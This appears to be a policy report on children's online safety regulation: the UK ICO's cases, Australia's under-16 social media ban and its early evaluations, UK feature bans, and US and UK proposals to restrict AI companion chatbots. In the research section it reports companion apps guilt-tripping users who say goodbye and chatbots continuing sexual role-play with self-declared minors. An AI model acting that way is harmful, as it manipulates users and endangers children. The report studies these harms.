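The Snap case shows how much an impact assessment depends on the company that writes it. If a company concludes that a high risk will remain despite its safeguards, it must consult the ICO before it starts using the data. Snap's first four assessments recorded a high remaining risk to 13- to 17-year-olds, but Snap had not consulted the ICO. Snap said in a signed witness statement that it had recorded this conclusion in error. The ICO accepted the explanation and found no breach.

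The ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) called the case "a warning shot for industry". But the ICO ruled only on Snap's impact assessment and the duty to consult. It did not decide whether Snap could lawfully keep summaries of teenagers' conversations or use their messages to select advertisements, or what the chatbot was allowed to say to them.

### Changes that companies made without a fine

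The broadest evidence that design rules change products comes from Steve Wood's 2024 study for the London School of Economics, *Impact of Regulation on Children's Digital Lives*. Wood counted 128 changes to children's safety and privacy that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024, including private accounts by default and limits on targeted advertising. The most changes, 42, came in 2021, the year companies had to start complying with the UK code.

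The timing suggests that the code had an effect, but the study cannot separate that effect from those of other pressures on the companies. In the same years, the EU was negotiating the Digital Services Act, the UK was preparing its Online Safety Act, and a former Facebook employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers. All four companies faced these pressures, so the study had no comparable companies that did not. It also counted announcements, so a new default for millions of accounts and a new page of advice for parents could each count as one change. Neither the total nor the timing shows whether children were safer afterwards. Wood had been a deputy commissioner at the ICO, and the research centre that published the study is a joint venture with 5Rights, which campaigned for the code.

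The ICO's progress update gives more direct evidence of whether the regulator caused changes, because it records what the ICO asked for and what each company then did. The ICO reviewed 32 social media and video platforms and questioned the default privacy settings of 12. Three of these, including Vimeo, convinced it that their practice was already good. Four, including the streaming site Twitch, made the changes it wanted, and two made some of them. Flickr and BeFriend restricted their services to adults, and Triller was unavailable in the UK.

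Several of these informal cases concerned the practices that the ICO's fines had not addressed. X stopped showing advertisements to children after the ICO intervened. The messaging app Viber turned off personalised advertising for under-18s. BeFriend stopped nudging users to share their precise location, and later barred minors altogether. The ICO has therefore acted on profiling and nudges through negotiation, which is quicker and cheaper than a contested fine. But negotiation sets no precedent for other companies, and outsiders have to rely largely on the ICO's account of what changed.

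The update's account is not entirely clear, since it gives the number of child users affected as more than three million in one place and refers to at least one million children who benefited in another. Both figures count children on platforms that changed and do not measure harm avoided.

Some children lost access as a result. Besides the two services that became adults-only, an app called Frog left the UK after the ICO raised questions about location data. Imgur blocked everyone in the UK, including adults, on 30 September 2025. Its owner, MediaLab, blamed market conditions, but told the ICO that it had stopped looking into age checks for the UK partly because of their cost. It has promised an impact assessment and suitable age checks if Imgur returns, possibly as an adults-only service. Small companies with few British users may find it cheaper to shut children out, or leave the UK, than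 to redesign a service for them.

The ICO's programme did not cover chatbots. In December 2025 it planned to turn next to ten mobile games and 17 platforms that rely mainly on users stating their own age. Its later agreements with ten AI developers concerned how those developers handle personal data in general.

### Action against chatbots under general law

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against a companion chatbot before any country had written a law for such chatbots. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind the app Replika, to stop using the data of people in Italy, after finding that the app did not check ages and gave replies unsuitable for children. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. Luka had said it excluded minors, but it had no means of doing so at the time of the 2023 order, and the Garante found that the age check it added later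 was still deficient. Luka had also failed to identify a lawful ground for using people's data and to explain that use properly.

The Garante's reasoning was similar to that behind the British fines. Unsuitable replies helped prompt it to intervene, but it imposed the fine for breaches involving data and age checks. The 2023 order had a more immediate effect than the fine because it stopped the service from using Italian data while the investigation continued.

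American regulators can use consumer protection law, which forbids unfair and deceptive business practices whether or not data was misused. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, said it had referred a complaint about Snap's My AI to the Department of Justice, though a referral is not a finding that Snap broke the law. The complaint alleged that the chatbot had caused risks and harm to young users. The ICO had closed its own case eight months earlier without deciding whether it had.

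That September the FTC opened a wider inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children before and after launch, make money from users' engagement, develop and approve characters, and enforce their age limits. These questions deal with chatbot design in much more depth than the ICO's fines dealt with social media design. But the FTC was using its power to study an industry, so the inquiry cannot itself lead to a fine or an order to change a product, though it can supply evidence for a later case.

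State attorneys general can go to court directly. In October 2023, 33 states jointly sued Meta. They alleged that the company had designed features of Instagram and Facebook to make young people use them compulsively, had misled the public about the dangers, and had collected data from under-13s without their parents' consent. The first allegation concerns the design itself, while the last resembles the British cases. In August 2026 Meta settled with US states over harm to children, and the podcast Serious Privacy discussed the settlement in *12 years in ICO Complaints (with Dom Smith) AND Meta settlement*.

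Two months later, eight US states sued OpenAI. States that bring consumer protection cases can generally ask a court to order changes to a product as well as payment. Such a case could therefore change how a company trains its chatbot and what the chatbot tells a child, neither of which the ICO's fines have changed.

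## What has Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s shown?

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect on 10 December 2025. It is the largest access ban that has been in force for a year, though the main studies so far cover only its first few months. In those months, platforms closed millions of accounts, but most under-16s kept using the services and reported no change in their wellbeing.

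### What the law requires

Companies must take "reasonable steps" to prevent Australians under 16 from having accounts, and they face fines of up to A$49.5 million (about US$34.5 million) if they don't. Children who keep their accounts face no penalty, and neither do their parents.

Fraser and Griffiths explain in *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024*, a digest for members of parliament, that the bill named no method of checking ages and left the guidelines to the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator. eSafety writes in *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first report of its two-year evaluation, that it told platforms to find and close existing accounts, stop children from opening new ones and let users appeal. Platforms also could not rely only on the age a user typed in.

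A company has not necessarily broken the law if a 14-year-old has an account on its platform. According to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a report on the first three months of compliance, the regulator has to consider all the steps a platform has taken together, and a court would ultimately decide whether they were reasonable. The regulator therefore has to study how a company's age checks work and judge whether they are good enough, much as it would under a design mandate.

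The law covers services that have social interaction between users as a significant purpose and let users post material. Services mainly for messaging, games, education or health are exempt. Private chatbots also fall outside the definition because their users don't interact with each other. eSafety cannot formally declare which services count, so each company must judge for itself, and courts settle disputes. But eSafety has published its view that the law covers ten platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. In March 2026 the communications minister, Anika Wells, added a rule that ties the definition more closely to addictive or otherwise harmful design features. eSafety concluded that the same ten platforms were still covered.

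The ban applies only to accounts. A child can still watch videos on some of these platforms without logging in.

### How many accounts platforms closed

A ban may lead platforms to close children's accounts, reduce how much children use the services, and make children better off. These three results are easy to confuse, but children who lose their accounts may keep watching without them, and watching less may not make them feel better.

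Closed accounts are the easiest result of the ban to count. In January 2026 eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* presented the first total as an early sign that platforms were taking meaningful action. By July the total had reached 5 million, according to Associated Press' *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed* (2026). That equals more than one in six Australians of any age, so it can't be the number of children who lost accounts. Many children had several accounts, and platforms also had to close dormant ones. eSafety had warned in March that the figures did not show whether a platform was complying.

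Surveys give a better idea of how many children lost their accounts. eSafety surveyed parents early in 2026, then followed up some of the children in its long-term evaluation, designed with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a separate study by researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia, published in the *British Medical Journal*.

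| Study | Sample and design | Had an account | Used the platforms | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety's parent survey | 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15, asked once, in January and February 2026, about before and after | Fell from 49.7% to 31.3% | No figure | No figure |
| eSafety's evaluation | 803 children aged 10 to 15, surveyed in November and December 2025 and again in March and April 2026 | Fell from 52.4% to 42.1% | Fell from 85.9% to 81.5% | No significant change |
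| University of Newcastle | 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17, studied before the ban and three months after it began | No figure | More than 85% of under-16s still did | No figure |

Parents reported a much larger fall in account-holding than children did. The samples cover different ages, but parents may also have missed accounts their children kept. Among children in the evaluation who had used social media in the past four weeks, the share whose parents didn't know rose from 23.3% to 33.3%, and among those aged 10 to 12 it rose from 35.4% to 49.1%. Some parents may have assumed the ban had worked, and some children may have become more secretive. Either way, parents who don't know their child is on TikTok are less likely to notice when something goes wrong there.

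Most children who kept their accounts did so easily. eSafety asked 357 of them how they had done it and allowed more than one answer. Half (50.2%) said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% said that their account listed them as 16 or older, and 18.2% said that an age check had got their age wrong. Only 10.9% had help from a parent, and 7.4% used a virtual private network, which can make a user appear to be in another country.

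### Whether children used social media less

Most children who lost their accounts kept using the platforms. Of the 803 children in eSafety's evaluation, 13% had an account before the ban and none three months later. This group included 10% of the sample who still used a platform, either logged out or through someone else's account. The other 3%, about 24 children, had not used any of the ten platforms in the previous four weeks.

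Much of the remaining use was of YouTube, which 73.6% of the children had watched in that period. But TikTok use barely changed either, falling from 35.8% to 34.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only Snapchat use fell by a statistically significant amount, from 31.5% to 27.9%. About three in five children said they used social media at least daily, as they had before.

The Newcastle study found much the same, but it also included teenagers too old for the ban, who offer a rough comparison. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds while it rose among those over 16, according to Xinhua. The ban may therefore have prevented an increase among the younger group. This is weak evidence at best, because the study had only 408 participants, split into several age groups. It also found that 15% to 19% of the adolescents used fake accounts and 9% to 29% used someone else's, depending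 on the platform.

Later figures are scarcer. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites data published in August in which teenagers' use of TikTok fell by one percentage point. The data came from Qustodio, a maker of parental-control software, whose customers are probably stricter than most parents.

Children also used some other online services more often. In eSafety's evaluation, the share who used messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and daily online gaming rose from 26.4% to 29%. More children used Pinterest, which eSafety did not class as restricted, and Reddit, which it did. How often they used AI chatbots and companions did not change significantly, so there was no early sign that the ban pushed children towards them. These comparisons are limited because the first survey took place around the end of the school year and the second during term, when children have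 other reasons to message each other. The evaluation also had no comparison group outside the ban.

### Whether children were better off

eSafety measured wellbeing by asking children about their sleep, self-esteem, psychological distress and general wellbeing. None of these changed significantly. Asked directly, 65.4% of the children said the ban had had no impact on them, 19.9% said it had been negative and 11.5% positive. Some missed group chats about sport or homework, while others were glad to spend less time on their phones.

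This is weak evidence about what would happen if children stopped using social media, because so few did. If stopping raised a child's wellbeing by half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores usually spread), that would be a large effect. But if only 3% of children stopped, the average for the whole sample would rise by just 0.015 standard deviations. Even if all 13% who lost their accounts gained half a standard deviation, the average would rise by only 0.065. The smallest change in average scores that the evaluation reported as significant was about 0.09, so the survey could easily have missed a benefit or harm to the children the ban affected most.

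Social pressure did ease. The share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74%, and the share who thought that children without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. This supports one of the better arguments for a national ban, which is that a parent who acts alone in forbidding social media isolates the child, whereas a law also applies to the child's friends. But actual use fell far less than children's impression of it, and eSafety accepts that publicity about the law may explain the change in perceptions.

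eSafety blames the small effects on platforms that did not check ages properly. Its evidence on why children kept their accounts supports this, although it also enforces the law and so has an interest in the explanation. For a government choosing between an access ban and a design mandate, however, the distinction matters less. Companies' reluctance to remove users is one of the things a ban has to overcome.

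The evaluation will continue until late 2027. Later reports will have larger samples, so they will be able to compare children who lost their accounts with those who kept them. This comparison should be more informative about wellbeing than the average for all children. The Australian Government says a separate review of the law must begin before December 2027.

### Enforcement and the court challenges

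In March 2026 eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide at least some of the cases by the middle of the year. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* lists among its concerns that some platforms had invited children who had already said they were under 16 to take an age check, and that some let children repeat the same check until they passed. The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, told FBC News that one platform had allowed users an average of 24 attempts a day at its face check, but had since stopped.

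The regulator has thus changed some companies' behaviour through pressure alone, as the ICO did in the UK, but it has been slower to impose penalties. The Nightly's *Sweeping changes to under-16 social media ban as maximum penalty doubled* reported that no platform had yet paid a fine when the government announced in June that it would double the maximum. The higher maximum of A$99 million would apply to systematic breaches, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Albanese and Wells, in *Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law*, also promised the Commissioner wider powers to demand information.

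The lower house passed the bill on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert, *House of Representatives passed Online Safety Amendment*), and a Senate committee backed it in August (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*). In October Wells said the Commissioner was using new powers to prepare Federal Court cases over the same five services. Stanciuc reports that the Commissioner had not filed any by then. The companies say they are obeying the law, and by August Meta said it had blocked over 750,000 suspected under-16 accounts on Facebook and Instagram.

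Two constitutional challenges reached Australia's High Court on 3 November. In the first, a Sydney rights group called the Digital Freedom Project argues that the law deprives young people of the freedom of political communication implied in the constitution (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*). In the second, Reddit raises political expression and privacy, and argues that it does not belong in the same category as the other platforms.

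The government's lawyers told the court that the burden on political communication was "indirect in nature and modest in extent". They listed seven risks to children from the design features of social media, including addictive use, poor sleep and depression, the Associated Press reported. If design features cause these harms, a judge might ask why the law removes children instead of the features. The early results could help either side, because children who can still use the platforms have lost little political speech but gained little protection. The judges will probably take months to rule.

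Australia has also added a design mandate. On 25 November 2026 its parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires online services, including games and AI chatbots, to reduce the risk of foreseeable harm. According to *Australia passes online safety law* (McGuirk, 2026), fines could run to billions of dollars, far more than under the account ban. The opposition has promised to repeal the law if it wins the 2028 election.

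### The UK's ban on platforms with particular features

The UK will bar under-16s from holding accounts on most large social media platforms from 26 May 2027. In June 2026, the government planned to copy Australia's model, which first considers whether a platform has a social purpose, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026). The regulations the government announced on 7 December instead select services mainly by their design.

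According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026), the ban covers a platform where users can view other users' content if it has either an infinite feed, which keeps loading posts as the user scrolls, or persuasive features combined with a prominent way to interact with other users. Persuasive features include displayed likes, stories that disappear after a set time, and recommender algorithms, which choose what to show each user.

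The government expects the test to cover Discord, Pinterest and nine of the ten platforms on Australia's list, all except Kick. Ofcom will publish the final list in May. Messaging apps and services mainly for education, health or music will stay open to children.

A company can avoid the ban by changing its product. Self (2026), in *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027*, gives the example of a platform that replaces its infinite feed with a simple one. Under the government's wording, this change would be enough only if the platform did not also meet the second part of the test.

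| Change to a platform that has all the features | Does the ban still apply? |
|---|---|
| Remove only the infinite feed | Yes, because it still has persuasive features and prominent interaction |
| Remove only the persuasive features | Yes, because it still has an infinite feed |
| Remove the infinite feed and all the persuasive features | No |
| Remove the infinite feed and make interaction less prominent, but keep the recommender | Probably not |

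The last row describes a possible loophole. A video service could end its feed after a fixed number of clips and move the comments to a separate page, while its recommender still chose videos to keep a 13-year-old watching. Ofcom would have to decide whether the feed was really finite and whether interaction was still prominent.

The UK measure is therefore an access ban that works partly as a design mandate, because companies can accept under-16s if they remove certain features, or keep every feature and exclude them. California's legislature was more direct in A.B. 1709, banning the features themselves.

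Whether a company removes these features or excludes under-16s will depend on how much the features earn. Pinterest might lose fairly little revenue by giving up endless scrolling. TikTok is built around a recommender and an infinite feed, and would probably lose far more revenue from adults by removing them for everyone than it could earn from British under-16s. If Ofcom treated a plainer version for children as a separate service, a company could keep the features for adults and still admit children, which would make redesign much more attractive.

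To address one of the gaps that Australia's ban exposed, the UK government also intends to introduce further rules by May 2027 to stop platforms from offering features such as infinite feeds to people without an account. It plans to restrict livestreaming and contact with strangers for under-16s across a wider range of services. Users aged 16 and 17 would have autoplay off and a night-time curfew on by default, but could change both settings. Anna Sabine, a Liberal Democrat spokesperson, told Self that the ban was still "riddled with loopholes" and that children would move to smaller and possibly more harmful platforms.

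Any incentive to redesign also depends on enforcement. Ofcom will be able to fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and platforms will have to use "highly effective" age checks. If those checks work no better than Australia's did in the first few months, a company could keep its infinite feed and most of its under-age users, so it would have little reason to redesign.

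## What would a ban on AI companions cover, and what would it cost?

Australia's account ban does not stop children from using private chatbots. A company, Character.AI, made the best-known attempt to keep minors away from companion chatbots when it stopped under-18s from chatting freely with its characters in November 2025. A bill in the US Senate would impose a similar rule on every AI companion, while the UK and Australia have set narrower limits.

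### How Character.AI removed open-ended chat

Character.AI let people invent characters and talk to them for as long as they liked. It grew to more than 20 million users and 10 million characters, and many of the characters' creators were young, according to The Conversation's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026). The company had already added parental controls and stricter content filters when it announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November.

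In the meantime they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit that shrank as the deadline approached, Fortune (2025) reported. The company also introduced an age-assurance system to sort users into age bands. It promised to set up and fund an independent non-profit to work on the safety of AI entertainment, according to MLex (2025).

SiliconANGLE (2025) put the number affected at about 10% of users, or roughly two million people. The true number may have been higher, because children could easily sign up with a false age.

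Teenagers could keep their Character.AI accounts and still make videos. In place of open-ended chat they got Stories, a format for making interactive fiction with their favourite characters (Silberling, 2025, *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat*). The company had in effect imposed a feature ban on itself, although chat was most of what it offered.

Character.AI explained its decision by saying that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". A filter that blocks sexual messages doesn't help a 14-year-old who has come to prefer her chatbot character to her friends. The company was also facing several lawsuits, so its decision is only weak evidence that it thought safe chat for teenagers was impossible.

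### Where the teenagers went

*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, cites only anecdotes about whether the age limit kept them out, but these suggest that some were still getting in. Others were distressed at losing access. One wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days," according to Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*. Child-safety advocates praised the age limit, though Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about how the company would verify ages.

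The best evidence that teenagers moved elsewhere comes from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). Its reporters found Reddit threads where many teenagers asked for alternatives, and interviewed four developers of small companion services. Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven in January 2026, said he was "totally trying to capitalise" on people leaving Character.AI. He said his core users were aged 16 to 25. Minh Luong got the first 10,000 users of his service, OpenCharacter, by commenting on Reddit posts and paying a few TikTok influencers.

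These services were less safe. Many companion sites that the reporters reviewed asked users only to tick a box to confirm their age. OpenCharacter let users connect models whose safeguards had been removed. Noé Campo, who built Seewa AI in three weeks, could read every conversation on it, although the site told users that their chats were encrypted. He had also set up automatic emails to users who stopped chatting. One said "I miss you" and asked about a boss the user had complained about.

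The interviews do not show how many teenagers moved to other services. Seewa had nearly 400 users. OpenCharacter had 100,000, according to Luong, but it did not collect their ages, and some may have joined for reasons unrelated to Character.AI's decision. Even if all 100,000 were displaced teenagers, they would make up only one in 20 of the two million affected. Many more may have moved to larger uncensored services, and some may have stopped using companions, but nobody appears to have counted either group.

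### Which chatbots the GUARD Act would cover

The GUARD Act (S. 3062), which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, would bar everyone under 18 from AI companions. A Senate committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that opposes such bans. It was still a bill that August. California's governor had already vetoed a state ban on AI companions.

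The bill also competes with other child-safety proposals. The House passed its own package in June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that differences with the Senate left the package's future unclear. A Senate committee later advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

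Hawley's 2026 replacement text, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), defines an AI companion in two steps. First, the chatbot must behave in a way that "simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction with the user". Second, it must do at least one of the following:

- give "persistent responses suggesting affection or attachment directed toward the user";
- engage in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user";
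- keep up a lasting persona and present itself as "a sentient being, fictional character, or social entity".

The bill excludes chatbots that can only give limited replies within a narrow purpose. Applied to some ordinary cases, the definition gives these results:

| Chatbot | Would it be an AI companion? |
|---|---|
| A character that tells a girl it misses her | Yes; it expresses attachment and simulates a relationship |
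| An assistant that only explains schoolwork | Probably not |
| An assistant that also comforts a girl whose friend is ignoring her | Probably; she makes an emotional disclosure, and a sympathetic reply may simulate emotional interaction |
| A French tutor that always plays the same café owner | Unclear; it plays a fictional character, but may not simulate a relationship |
| An airline's booking chatbot | No; its purpose is too narrow |

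The definition therefore probably covers general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. A company could argue that a few kind words are not "sustained" emotional interaction, but "sustained" may apply only to relationships. The definition also applies to a whole chatbot rather than to individual conversations, so minors would lose its homework help too.

The company could avoid this by giving minors a version that briefly suggests talking to an adult when a child confides in it. The GUARD Act would then work partly as a crude design mandate. It would give companies a reason to remove warmth from a chatbot along with manipulation, because the second condition on the list does not distinguish a character that begs a child to stay from an assistant that listens to her and tells her to call a friend.

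The ban would also affect adults. On the day the law took effect, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved they were an adult, and typing in a birth date would not be enough. Companies would have to repeat the check periodically. Each violation could cost up to $250,000. If the definition covers ChatGPT, the freeze and the age checks would apply to adults who have never wanted a companion.

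So a few words in a law matter a great deal to companies that sell assistants. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to get state chatbot laws worded to exempt some of their main products.

### Where the UK and Australia draw the line

The UK government plans to bar under-18s from a much smaller group of chatbots. In June 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said the ban would cover chatbots that mainly offer sexual or romantic role-play, according to a law firm's note, CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026). The fuller plan that followed in July, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), describes them as services that "primarily offer sexualised content". An app whose devoted boyfriend character never says anything sexual could fit the first description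 but not the second. The government left the exact definitions to later regulations.

Other chatbots would stay open to children but could not offer them sexual role-play features. They would also have to impose regular breaks on under-18s. The government has not yet decided how long or frequent these breaks should be and has asked an expert panel for advice. Customer-service chatbots would be exempt. The UK plan combines an access ban for one kind of service with a feature ban and a design mandate for others.

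The rules on breaks and sexual features would apply to general-purpose assistants and to companion apps that offer a 14-year-old a best friend, but the access ban would not. Of those who answered the government's full consultation, 80% saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship. They chose to take part, so they do not represent the public, but the plan does little to address their concern. A break may get a child to bed without making her less attached to the chatbot. The government has said it may ban certain services that give harmful mental health advice if other measures fail.

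British schools already work to a stricter standard. According to CMS, the Department for Education tells developers of AI products for schools not to imply that a chatbot has emotions or to cultivate personal relationships with pupils. Their products should avoid phrases such as "No one else will understand". These rules address attachment while still allowing AI tutors, but they depend on a school choosing the supplier, and a child at home can choose any app she likes.

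Australia regulates what chatbots produce. Under industry codes that took effect in March 2026, services must protect children from chatbots that can generate sexually explicit material or encourage self-harm, suicide or disordered eating, for instance by checking ages. The codes cover an assistant that can produce such material, but children can still use it if the company keeps that material from them. The codes largely do not cover a companion that does none of these things, even if it becomes a child's closest confidant.

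| Rule | What under-18s would lose | Does it cover a general-purpose assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (US bill) | All AI companions | Probably, if the assistant responds to emotional disclosures |
| UK plan | Sexualised chatbots, and sexual role-play on others | Yes for breaks and sexual features; no for the access ban |
| Australian codes | Sexually explicit and other specified harmful material | Yes, if it can produce that material, but children may still use it |

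### What studies of teenagers have found

The case for going as far as the GUARD Act depends on how companions affect the teenagers who use them. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (September 2026), Namvarpour, Chang and Razi analyzed what young people write about AI companions on Reddit. They collected 895,600 posts from 260 communities, filtered them by keyword, and used a language model to identify those probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. They sorted 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts by topic.

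Many posts described how chatbots had helped. Users turned to them when parents were unavailable or friends did not know what to say. One user tried out different pronouns in a chat and came to understand their gender better. Another practised romantic conversations and then found the confidence to confess to a crush.

Others described giving up sleep, schoolwork and friends. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, and another had a panic attack when they found the site down. Some characters continued sexual role-play after users said they were under age. Namvarpour and colleagues stress that users felt guilt or grief even though they knew the chatbot was artificial, so a reminder that "this is an AI" is unlikely to prevent attachment.

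The study cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers searched for words linked to attachment, distress and overuse, which favoured posts about problems. They also used a model to infer ages from the text. In a check on 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model labelled as written by teenagers were, but it missed about a quarter of teenagers' posts. People who write on Reddit about their chatbot are probably also more involved with it than most users.

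Research on the apps themselves gives firmer evidence about design. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School analysed 1,200 exchanges in which users said goodbye on six popular companion apps, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported. In 37.4% of them, the app responded with emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty. A follow-up study found that these tactics could increase engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. This research shows that the apps use manipulative tactics and that the tactics keep users engaged, but it doesn't show how they affect a teenager over a year.

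Most evidence on wellbeing comes from older users. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), a Brookings Institution policy brief, cites a 2025 study of ChatGPT users by Phang and colleagues that found some benefits from moderate use but more loneliness among heavy users. Lonely people may also use chatbots more, so it is unclear which came first. The brief also cites a study of students who used the companion app Replika, 3% of whom said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. In a 2025 Autonomy Institute survey of British 18- to 24-year-olds, 17% said they had felt dependent on an AI companion.

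None of these researchers compared teenagers who lost a companion with similar teenagers who kept one. Character.AI's decision made that comparison possible because it cut off 17-year-olds but not 18-year-olds.

### Attachment and the burden of proof

Bernstein distinguishes three kinds of harm in arguing that minors should be kept away from AI companions. Some chatbots encourage self-harm or sexualise children, and companies can add safeguards against that. Some use flattery and pleas to keep users talking, and legislators can ban such features. But a companion that did neither could still replace friends. Teenagers learn to get on with people partly through disagreement and embarrassment, which they don't experience with a companion that is always available and reassuring. Bernstein concludes that restricting access protects children most completely because it addresses all three harms.

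The best reply is that attachment also depends on design. Namvarpour and colleagues propose companions that let users control what they remember, never act jealous or abandoned, and make it easy to leave. If apps respond to more than a third of goodbyes with manipulation, companies could make them much easier to leave before a ban is needed. This reply is stronger for an assistant, which can be kind to a child without pretending to need them, than for a character built to be a child's girlfriend or best friend, where the company is selling the attachment itself.

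Whether to ban AI companions depends largely on who has the burden of proof, because the evidence is too thin for either side to prove its case. Drug companies must show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, and Bernstein wants companion companies to show that their products have working safeguards, do not foster excessive use and do not displace human relationships. Baroness Kidron, who founded a children's digital rights charity, likewise told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that chatbots should meet safety rules before they reach users, as toys and cars do.

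Bernstein prefers to call such bans "recalls", because a recalled product can return once its maker has fixed it. The term fits the brief's own proposal better than the GUARD Act, which gives no authority the power to test a companion and approve it for minors. Even a company that had made its companion safe could serve minors again only by offering a chatbot that no longer counts as a companion. A true recall would need a regulator, a standard and a way to run careful trials with teenagers, and the bill provides none of them.

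### Lost help, displacement, privacy and parents

ITIF objects to a ban mainly because it would take away support that is available at any hour. It cites research in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental health advice, and notes that more than half of rural America is short of mental health professionals. Namvarpour and colleagues report that one user relied on a companion app to manage their mental health until an age restriction locked them out. Other users accepted limits on sexual content but objected to losing comfort and creative play as well.

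But teenagers who seek help from a chatbot may not get it, and companion chatbots did badly in the simulated crises that Saha and colleagues cited. The loss would therefore be smaller than ITIF suggests if a ban covered only dedicated companions and left teenagers with an assistant that handled crises well. The GUARD Act's wider definition might cover that assistant too.

The concern that children would move to other products is harder to answer. Bernstein suggests making Apple and Google remove rule-breaking companion apps from their American stores, and putting pressure on payment companies. The aim is to change most companies' incentives, not to catch every one. This would probably work against large apps. It would do less about a website that one person built in three weeks and promotes on Reddit, and that lets a child send ten free messages a day without an app store or a credit card.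 CMS warns that an outright ban could push children towards such products. But the evidence from Character.AI shows only that some teenagers moved, and a ban that sent a few to worse services could still protect many others.

Adults would also lose some privacy under a ban, because companies cannot turn away minors without checking everyone's age. ITIF says this would shut out adults who cannot prove their age or do not want to give up their anonymity. To limit the harm, the GUARD Act would let companies rely on a check already made by a phone's operating system or an app store. Companies could collect only the data they needed and could not sell or share it. These rules would reduce the risk of a leak but would not help adults who refuse to be identified.

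Lastly, ITIF objects that a ban takes the decision away from parents, who know their own children. A chatbot that is bad for one child may help another practise talking to people. But parents often do not know which chatbots their children use. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compares Reddit posts by parents and teenagers. Of the posts that named a platform, 62% of the 996 by teenagers named Character.AI, compared with 40% of the 62 by parents. Parents also wrote less often about children using AI for emotional support. The sample of parents is small, and parents who post about AI are probably better informed than most.

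Not all groups that campaign for children want to bar them from AI companions. Rowan Ferguson of the Molly Rose Foundation, a British safety charity, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that any government action must include chatbots, but did not call for a general ban. Kidron's demand for safety rules before launch is compatible with letting children use products that meet those rules.

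### Parental controls in the CHATBOT Act

The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would leave most of the decision about children's chatbot use to parents. Children under 13 would use chatbots through family accounts with limits on time and memory, according to ITIF. Parents could adjust privacy settings and switch off rewards and push notifications. The bill is a design mandate because companies would have to build these controls. It would also ban targeted advertising on chatbots and have the National Science Foundation study how chatbots affect children's social development.

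Parental controls are more useful than a ban for a family that pays attention, because a mother could turn off the 11.40 pm notifications and keep the help with fractions. But the controls protect a child only if her parents use them. Bernstein argues that children routinely get round such tools and that companies have little reason to make them work well.

Close supervision can also endanger children. ITIF supports parental controls but objects that the bill would have companies collect logs of children's conversations. A girl who is working out whether she is gay, or is afraid of her father, may be talking to a chatbot because she cannot talk at home. Showing her parents the log could put her at risk. A system that sent alerts only for signs of serious danger would reveal less about her, but someone would still have to decide whom it should alert.

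Another bill has moved from parental permission towards limits on the chatbot itself. Senator Jon Husted's first CHAT Act would have barred minors from AI companions unless a parent registered the account, and ITIF complained that its definition covered ChatGPT and even Siri. In July 2026 Husted and Senator Andy Kim introduced a second version, which would sort chatbots into tiers and require protective settings for minors and contact details for their parents. It would also ban chatbots from interacting romantically with children or encouraging self-harm, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

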